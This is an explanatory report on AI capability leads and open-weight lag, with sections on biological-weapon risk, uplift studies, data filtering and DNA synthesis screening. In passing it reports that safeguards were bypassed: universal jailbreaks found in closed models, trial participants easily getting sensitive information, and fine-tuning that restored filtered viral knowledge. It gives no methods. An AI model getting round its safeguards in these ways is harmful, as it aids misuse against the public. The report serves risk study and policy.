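Project Glasswing gave software companies time to repair their code, but biology has no equivalent of a software patch. If a developer discovers that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the defences are vaccines, disease surveillance, hospital capacity and control over materials, which take months or years to build. Because some biological models are cheap to train, the developers that spend the most may not be the first to find the danger.

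### The same lead buys less

Serious open-source flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was a record, and producing enough for everyone took much longer. A lead of 143 days, like Anthropic's over GLM-5.3, would have covered less than half of those 11 months.

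A biological warning is also less specific than a software one. When Mythos Preview found the flaw in OpenBSD, the maintainers knew what to fix. But people who learn that a model is good at virology still don't know which disease to prepare for, so their preparation has to be general.

Pilz and colleagues think that biotechnology may favour attackers. They advise governments to watch for capabilities that favour attackers and to develop ways of restricting them before they spread.

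Defenders have one advantage. A biological attack needs physical work, which takes time, can fail and may attract attention, whereas an attacker with a working software exploit can use it the same day.

### Warnings on suspicion

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone trying to get a biological weapon. In July OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. That rating is for models that could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this. Both companies acted before they had proof, which gave the public more time but left outsiders unsure how seriously to take the warning.

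Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached only CB-1, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still gives biology as a reason for restricting the company's strongest models.

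OpenAI has extended its "High" rating to its cheaper products. TokenFeed's *OpenAI’s fastest model is now a biosecurity concern* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of the company's fast models to receive it. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, not biology.

A warning issued only at the upper threshold could easily come too late, because biological defences take so long to put in place. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes extra levels between the lower and upper thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes for an attacker. Anthropic already does something like this informally by adding protections to models it places below CB-2.

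### What the tests measure

In the simplest tests, a model answers questions that experts find hard. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). But a model's score is weak evidence of what a person could do with its help, so researchers also compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. They call the difference in performance "uplift".

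*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices did not know how to use them well. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

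The study was small. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, and 47 with technical training did the programming ones. But it was larger than many earlier trials, which Zhang and colleagues say had as few as eight to ten participants.

In a virology trial by Anthropic, plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.5 for plans written with Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for plans by people with only the internet, according to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*. The improvement is large, but a single critical failure can ruin a plan. In a later tabletop study, Anthropic found that teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists.

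The newest models still seem weak at inventing threats. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous new ideas from GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards removed. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialist knowledge, so the result may not hold for a skilled user. OpenAI also had an outside company test how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could run alone, but has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

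### A trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on practical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet and the best models of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other half had only the internet. Both groups worked on the same five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus but used a harmless one.

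| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no measurable difference to the main result, but with only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed an effect. The data fit anything from a 76% cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, even when they did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

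One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later reanalysis by researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that bad advice was also to blame. In one task, participants first had to choose materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly, but their notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method. Twelve of those 29 finished the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41%, not the 21% implied by the original count.

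The people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory, so 41% could be too high for the rest. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial could show more uplift.

The trial was also slow compared with the lead closed models have over open-weight ones. It ended in August 2025, and the results appeared the following February. By then the best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, so they had probably overtaken the models in the trial.

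### Is knowledge what stops attackers?

If skill and materials are the main obstacles, a model with more knowledge of virology than a professor may add little danger. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but failed to produce an effective biological weapon. It used nerve gas instead in its 1995 attack on Tokyo's trains, which killed 13 people, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford University, thinks today's chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on the risk, according to enikos.gr's *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis.

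Several SecureBio scientists disagree with the emphasis on skill. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), they distinguish basic techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose a new kind of failure, which takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to harm need only basic skills. More than 130,000 people earned biology degrees in the United States in 2022 alone, so those skills are common.

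The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, so basic skills are easy to pick up. Yet only about one in 17 of all participants completed the core sequence, even though they had a laboratory and the right materials. Real attackers would have to obtain both without raising suspicion, but they could take longer than eight weeks or already have some training. The trial didn't test people with training, who are probably more of a concern than complete beginners.

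Aum's failure is also less reassuring than it looks, because skill and knowledge are not completely separate obstacles. If the cult failed partly because its members made mistakes they could not diagnose, an AI model that is good at troubleshooting could have helped them.

### How close the open-weight models are

Open-weight models appear to be only months behind closed ones in biology. SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, found the open-weight GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the sensitive biology tasks. The nonprofit Far.ai also found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but their developers can still fix these weaknesses.

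CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence about the model's safeguards but not about its skill in biology.

In CAISI's general science tests, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% on difficult olympiad questions in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5 and 83.0% for Mythos Preview. This gap is much smaller than the one CAISI found in building exploits. The leading developers may therefore have a shorter head start in scientific knowledge than in hacking, although olympiad questions are a poor proxy for dangerous laboratory work.

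These results are for GLM-5.2. The extra training that produced GLM-5.3 may have helped less in biology than in hacking, because laboratory procedures are harder to check automatically.

In August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tried to measure how much more dangerous other people could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI had rated below "High". In biology it was at most slightly better than the open-weight models already available, and this helped persuade OpenAI to go ahead with the release.

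Every developer of open-weight models should run this kind of test, but OpenAI's comparison has a flaw. If a new model passes whenever it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, small increases in risk can add up to a large one. The result also depended on the training methods of 2025, and later methods may add more capability, as Z.ai's improvement of GLM-5.2 suggests.

### Models that need little compute

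Specialised biological models learn from DNA or protein data instead of ordinary text, and some need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues put AlphaFold's training at 10<sup>20</sup> operations, a thousandth of GPT-3's. If a modern chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, that much compute costs about $200. The data, expertise and failed experiments cost far more, but a bigger computing budget would not have given a developer much of a lead.

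When thousands of groups can already afford the training, the first to succeed will probably be the one with the right idea and data.

Google DeepMind, one of the richest developers, built AlphaFold first, but the academic team behind RoseTTAFold soon came close. In genome design, smaller organisations lead. Researchers at Stanford and the nonprofit Arc Institute used two models called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs produced viruses that killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses do not infect people, and scientists hope to use similar ones against resistant infections. Still, the work shows that an AI model can write a functioning genome, and no frontier developer could have given the first warning.

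Some of these models are large. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, which implies roughly 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, several times GPT-3's total. A student could not have paid for that training but does not need to, because the Arc Institute published the weights.

Governments that monitor only the largest training runs would miss most of this. They would also need to know about unusual biological datasets and research groups that may never have tested a model for misuse.

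### Leaving dangerous material out

A developer can also try to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology. This is more practical than for hacking, because most of biology has nothing to do with weapons.

The best evidence on language models comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, AISI and elsewhere. They filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without hurting their performance on unrelated tasks. Further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text did not restore the knowledge. Safeguards added after base training usually fail after much less training.

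The protection had a serious gap, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find some of it by itself. The models were also small, and a much larger one might work out missing facts from the general biology it had learned. Filtering therefore makes a downloaded model less useful to an attacker who lacks the information but does little to stop one who already has it.

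Leaving dangerous data out of training seems to be a weaker safeguard for specialised models. The developers of Evo 2 left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black and colleagues trained the published model further on data of this kind, and it recovered some of its ability to make predictions about such viruses, though on one important test its predictions were only a little better than chance. The experiment suggests that leaving data out delays the ability but does not prevent it permanently. The safeguard also works only if every developer uses it, and nobody can remove the knowledge from models that are already public.

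### Checking orders for DNA

Controls on physical materials work regardless of which model an attacker uses. Many laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check the customer's identity. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea of screening back to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Companies developed screening software a few years later, but using it was voluntary.

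In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for compulsory screening in an open letter described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Several leading DNA manufacturers also signed the letter. Responsible suppliers have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete with companies that save money by not screening.

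On 5 November the White House issued a DNA screening policy that covers part of the synthetic DNA market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

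The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, who can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and both chambers have bills that would do so. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of an article in *Science*, quotes experts who welcome the policy but doubt that NIST has the money to carry it out.

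This kind of preparation is poorly suited to a short lead because it is slow. President Trump ordered the new policy in May 2025, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. The White House missed its deadline by 15 months, and the rules will not be fully in force until October 2027. The whole process will take 29 months, about six times as long as Anthropic's lead over GLM-5.3. The final stage alone, from publication to full force, takes 340 days.

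Progress elsewhere is also gradual. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep their American customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, which would still leave some that don't.

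Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one of many tools, and that governments should spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness. That spending would also help against natural outbreaks, so it would not be wasted if the warnings about AI proved exaggerated. The UK has taken a step toward this with an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to speed up work on vaccines and medicines and will study how to prevent misuse. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

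## How long the lead lasts: the measurements compared

Anthropic led every open-weight developer at building exploits for 143 days, counting from its announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. That figure covers one ability and one pair of models. Several groups have measured the lag between closed and open-weight models more broadly, and found anywhere from about two months to ten. Much of the spread comes from their testing different abilities and counting between different dates. A lag of four to seven months is a fair summary for 2026.

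### One model, five lags

In the basic calculation, researchers take an open-weight model, find the closed model it matches most closely on some test, and count the days between the two release dates.

GLM-5.2 is a good example because many groups tested it. Z.ai published its weights on 16 June 2026. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the model attempted 70 short hacking tasks five times each and succeeded about as often as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 131 days (4.3 months) before GLM-5.2.

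AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, which left it level with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, so the lag on this test was 204 days, or 6.7 months.

CAISI's assessment, on the website of its parent agency, NIST, adds a match for overall ability. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes another match, from a Mozilla report on open models.

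| Test | Closest closed model | Its release | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: work at a computer's command line | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 61 days (2.0 months) |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| CAISI's tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 187 days (6.1 months) |
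| AISI's simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 204 days (6.7 months) |

The lag for GLM-5.2 alone ranges from two months to nearly seven. On Semgrep's test of a single type of web flaw, GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Claude Code, so there was no lag.

In hacking, the lag seems to be longer on long tasks. AISI treats its network results as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. But Moonshot's Kimi K3, the next strong open-weight model, fits the pattern. In a joint AISI and CAISI test published on NIST's website, it reached step 17 of the corporate attack on average. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's earlier tests, which would put Kimi K3 between five and six months behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. *How Far Behind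 Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports a lag of only 95 days for Kimi K3 on a general index.

### Averages over many models

A single pair of models may be unusual, so Epoch AI averages over many dates. It compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the latest date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months.

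That rule is generous to the open-weight models. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required a higher score outright, the average gap rose to six months.

A rough check favours the longer figure. The average gap in score was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best score takes 6.9 months to rise 8 points. The four-month figure is still useful for planning defences, because it is about the earliest a follower might plausibly have caught up.

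Epoch AI's previous estimate, from October 2025, was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3. It covered the period since January 2023 and also counted statistical ties. The gap varied widely around this average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B briefly closed the gap by matching the best closed model.

Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind. He counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had at least the same score, with no allowance for ties. By that method Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model of late 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a figure taken at release is always lower than an average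 over time.

The same effect explains most of an apparent disagreement about GLM-5.3. CAISI put the model about four months behind at hacking, while Epoch's index of hacking ability puts it six to seven months behind. On that index, GLM-5.3 scores 160, GPT-5.4 (released on 5 March) scores 157 and Mythos Preview (announced on 7 April) scores 165 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best closed models therefore passed 160 between those two dates. The lag is 6.3 to 7.4 months if counted to mid-October, when Epoch published the comparison, but 4.7 to 5.8 months if counted to 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights.

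### Public tests, private tests and effort

The longest estimates come from private benchmarks, whose questions are secret. A forum analysis from spring 2026 used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For each benchmark, it set a series of target scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each score. The gap was 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones.

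A likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them harder for public tests, or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks, and warns that its average gap may be too short for that reason. It found a gap of about seven months on its test of furniture assembly, an ability few developers are likely to train for.

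But the estimate of 8–10 months may be too high. People who run private tests often send the questions to outside hosting companies so that the model's developer never sees them. A badly configured host can make an open-weight model perform worse. Some developers of closed models have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests, which may have raised their models' scores.

How hard the testers try matters at least as much. Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open-weight models trailed by 5.7 months on this measure, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1-hour to 10.5-hour tasks when the researchers let it use ten million tokens instead of two million. Lyptus found that task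 length doubles every 5.7 months, so the larger token budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is longer than most of the lags in dispute.

An attacker who spends more than the testers did can therefore close much of the measured gap. AISI says it made no special effort to get the best results from the open-weight models and probably underestimates them slightly. Semgrep co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media (*More Mythos-like models are coming*) that the biggest differences in his company's tests came from the software around the model, not the choice of model.

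Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months uses METR's data on task length. Mozilla promotes open models, and its technology chief has called the report partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch's. The report's growth rates are harder to believe. Mozilla calculates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would let open-weight models catch up in about 11 months. METR has since reported a doubling time of 3.6 months at the frontier, which is shorter than either.

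The table collects the general estimates. "Clock stops" means the date from which the researchers counted back.

| Published | Source | Domain and method | Lag | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, averaged over score levels since 2023 | 3.5 months | When an open-weight model reaches each score |
| Spring 2026 | Forum analysis | 17 benchmarks, target scores | Public tests: 4–6 months; private: 8–10 | Open-weight release |
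| Spring 2026 | Lyptus Research | Hacking, task length | 5.7 months | – |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, averaged over days | 4 months; 6 without ties | Every day from January to May |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, closest closed model | 4–7 months; 6–10 through most of 2025 | Open-weight release |
| July 2026 | NIST (CAISI on GLM-5.2) | Closest closed model | General: 6 months; hacking: 4 | Open-weight release |
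| July 2026 | NIST (AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3) | Network attack, from step counts | 5–6 months | Open-weight release |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | General, task length | 4.4 months | – |
| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Hacking index | 6–7 months | Mid-October |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General index, newest model | 64 days, then 93 | Release, then 3 December |

### Time that outsiders don't see

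Nearly all of these measurements start from the date the public could first use the closed model. The developer had the model earlier, sometimes much earlier. According to Epoch's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Counting from the announcement would add 117 days to any lag behind o3, although OpenAI may have improved the model between the two dates.

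Other known cases are shorter. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the announcement. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to everyone 13 days later, on 13 October.

These cases suggest the hidden part usually lasts between two weeks and four months, but they include only models the public eventually heard about. A developer may also keep its best model for its own use and never announce it. Epoch gives this as another reason its average may understate the gap.

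The measured length of even a well-documented lead depends heavily on the starting date. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but only 80 days after Anthropic first sold the public a model of that class, Claude Fable 5. Software companies in Project Glasswing could use most of the 143 days, while other companies had to wait for Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked some of the most useful security work.

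Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before it published the weights, which shortens the warning. At least one organisation outside the American companies' control had the ability earlier than the lag suggests.

### How much ability a lag represents

A lag of a given number of months means a larger difference in ability when the frontier is moving faster. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every *D* months, models *L* months behind can complete tasks that are shorter by a factor of 2<sup>*L*/*D*</sup>. METR reported in November 2026 that *D* was about 3.6 for its tasks, which are mostly software. At that rate, a five-month lag is a factor of 2<sup>5/3.6</sup>, or about 2.6. When the best public models manage tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, models five months behind would manage tasks that take about ten hours.

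AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, but the gap in capability may have narrowed much less. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the older lag was a factor of 2.4 to 4.4 in task length and the newer one a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then improved much faster than that trend. If hacking now advances as fast as METR's software tasks, a lag of 4–7 months is a factor of 2.2 to 3.8, which is close to the older gap.

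AISI can't easily settle this because those two models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its test set. It was also unsure whether they reflected a faster trend or a one-time jump.

A factor can also mislead because some dangerous abilities appear suddenly. On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress towards an attack, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Yet Kimi K3 did not complete a full attack on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models completed 20 on average. Dennison had told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at turning a flaw into a working exploit. That fitted the evidence in July, but GLM-5.3 was available by the end of August. A lag measured on the newest open-weight model is little help in predicting what its competitors are about to publish.

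### From data centres to home computers

Not everyone can run a model whose weights have been published. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and the setup Mozilla describes for serving it uses at least 64 AI chips. According to Tom's Hardware, on a general index, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

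But an attacker can rent the hardware, and open-weight models are cheap to run. AISI compared the cost of one 100-million-token attempt at its simulated networks, based on the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Cost of one long attempt |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

DeepSeek V4-Pro is the weaker of the two open-weight models, but at that price an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the cost of one with Opus. On short tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

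A more recent test by the company Vals suggests that this price advantage has lasted. *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* (the-geek.ru) reports that an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two simulated company networks, while an OpenAI model restricted to vetted security partners completed 81%. An attack cost $2–3 with DeepSeek's model and $17–46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

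Frontier capabilities reach home computers last. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. At the growth rate METR currently measures, a 12-month lag means a tenfold difference in the length of tasks models can complete. Someone running a model at home would therefore be far behind the frontier, but their model would be at least as capable as any that existed a year before.

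The finding may not hold for the largest models of 2026. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) used scores for over 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. Kimi K3 would have to shrink 49-fold to fit on a card with 32 gigabytes of memory, which would take about 20 months at that rate. The estimate is crude because the tenfold figure is for a modest score and Kimi K3 may be larger than it needs to be.

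For some harms, existing models are already small enough to run on inexpensive hardware. Puri, a researcher at RAND, estimated the computing needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, using only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. He based the size of each campaign on a real one, such as the automated accounts that spread false claims about Brexit. Ten old Nvidia V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total second-hand, would provide more computing than his upper estimate for each campaign.

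Puri assumes that models of this size can do the work, though he acknowledges that this is not fully proven. He cites an experiment in which a model with 7 billion parameters was more persuasive on political topics than a human control group. He also found that ordinary business uses, such as training a recommendation system, need more computing than any of the attacks, so if governments limited compute enough to block the attacks, they would also block those uses.

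### The cases side by side

The individual cases vary more in what people did with the lead than in how long it lasted.

| Case | Length of the lead | What ended it | What people did with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | About 6 months from announcement | Two students published their own version | OpenAI and partners studied misuse and detection but found no reliable defence |
| OpenAI's o1 (2024) | 130 days from release | DeepSeek published R1 | OpenAI sold the model from the start, so defenders had no special head start |
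| Mythos Preview (2026) | 143 days from announcement | Z.ai published GLM-5.3 | Partners found over 10,000 serious flaws, but most reported open-source flaws remained unpatched |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Probably still running after 120 days | – | OpenAI secured its own systems and gave vetted defenders extra access |
| Biology | No clear start; a few months for general models | Open-weight models keep following | Governments began writing rules on DNA orders |

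The export order of June 2026 has no row because it only interrupted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and did not start or end a lead.

In each completed case, the lead ended when another group published a model. According to SC Media, Anthropic had expected many other companies to build models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI published one, GPT-5.5, after 16 days. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The first open-weight rival appeared in less than five months.

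Whether the lead had ended also depends on the measure. GLM-5.3 was about level with Mythos Preview at building exploits, but in October it was still five points behind on Epoch's broader hacking index. Some of the index scores come from only a few tests, so the five-point gap is uncertain.

Leads became much shorter between 2020 and 2025. Meta took almost two years to offer researchers a match for GPT-3. DeepSeek took 14 months to match GPT-4 and only 130 days to follow o1. GPT-2's lead of six months does not fit the trend because the model was small enough to train on donated compute.

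The evidence since early 2025 is mixed, but the long decline in the lag has probably slowed or stopped. The lag AISI measured in hacking has fallen, as have Raschka's figures for the leading Chinese models, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch's average has risen slightly, from 3.5 months to 4, although the uncertainty is larger than the change. The forum analysis found that the gap was smallest when R1 came out and had grown since.

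The lead in ability may have grown. When DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 in May 2024, the best closed model was about three points ahead of DeepSeek-V2 on Epoch's index, because the best models had barely improved in 14 months. In early 2026 the average gap was 8 points. Defenders now have fewer months than they had with GPT-4, but those with access to the best closed models have a larger advantage during that time.

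## Disclosure, restraint and preparation: what to do with the lead

A developer that finds a dangerous capability months before everyone else has to decide whom to tell, whether to sell the model and whether to keep building stronger ones. Governments have to decide how much effort to put into trying to prevent the capability from spreading and how much into preparing for it to spread. Much of the disagreement about these choices is over whether anyone can stop a capability from spreading or only delay it.

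### Telling people early

Defenders can't prepare for a capability they haven't heard of, but telling them early may also help attackers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out when publication helps one group more than the other. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed arguments from computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the software's maker before the public. OpenAI described its staged release in that field's language. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who copied the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that a software maker often gets only about a month's notice, much less time than OpenAI was taking.

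Shevlane and Dafoe think the comparison often fails. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. It helps defenders only if they meet the same two conditions and also have enough people working on a solution, a solution that works, and an easy way to get it to everyone at risk.

Software flaws usually meet all of these conditions, since a patch may take only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and often installs automatically. Published knowledge is harder to defend against in some other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to remove the master-key system from each building. A centrifuge design helps a country make a bomb but doesn't help others defend against one. Many misuses of AI seem closer to the lock problem than to software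 flaws. Criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no software patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. The only benefit of publication they consider is security, so publishing could still be right overall.

The attackers who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who is in that zone depends on what the developer discloses. The last three rows of this table follow the paper's reasoning, and the first two extend it to the cases of 2026.

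| What the developer discloses | Potential attackers who gain most | What defenders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| That the capability exists | Rival developers choosing what to work on | Start preparing and ask for access |
| Particular flaws the model found | Anyone who can attack before users install a fix | Repair those flaws |
| The training method | Strong research groups that nearly had it | Little, unless they train models |
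| Code | Groups with less skill | Build and test defences |
| Weights | Anyone who could not pay for the training | Run the model on their own systems |

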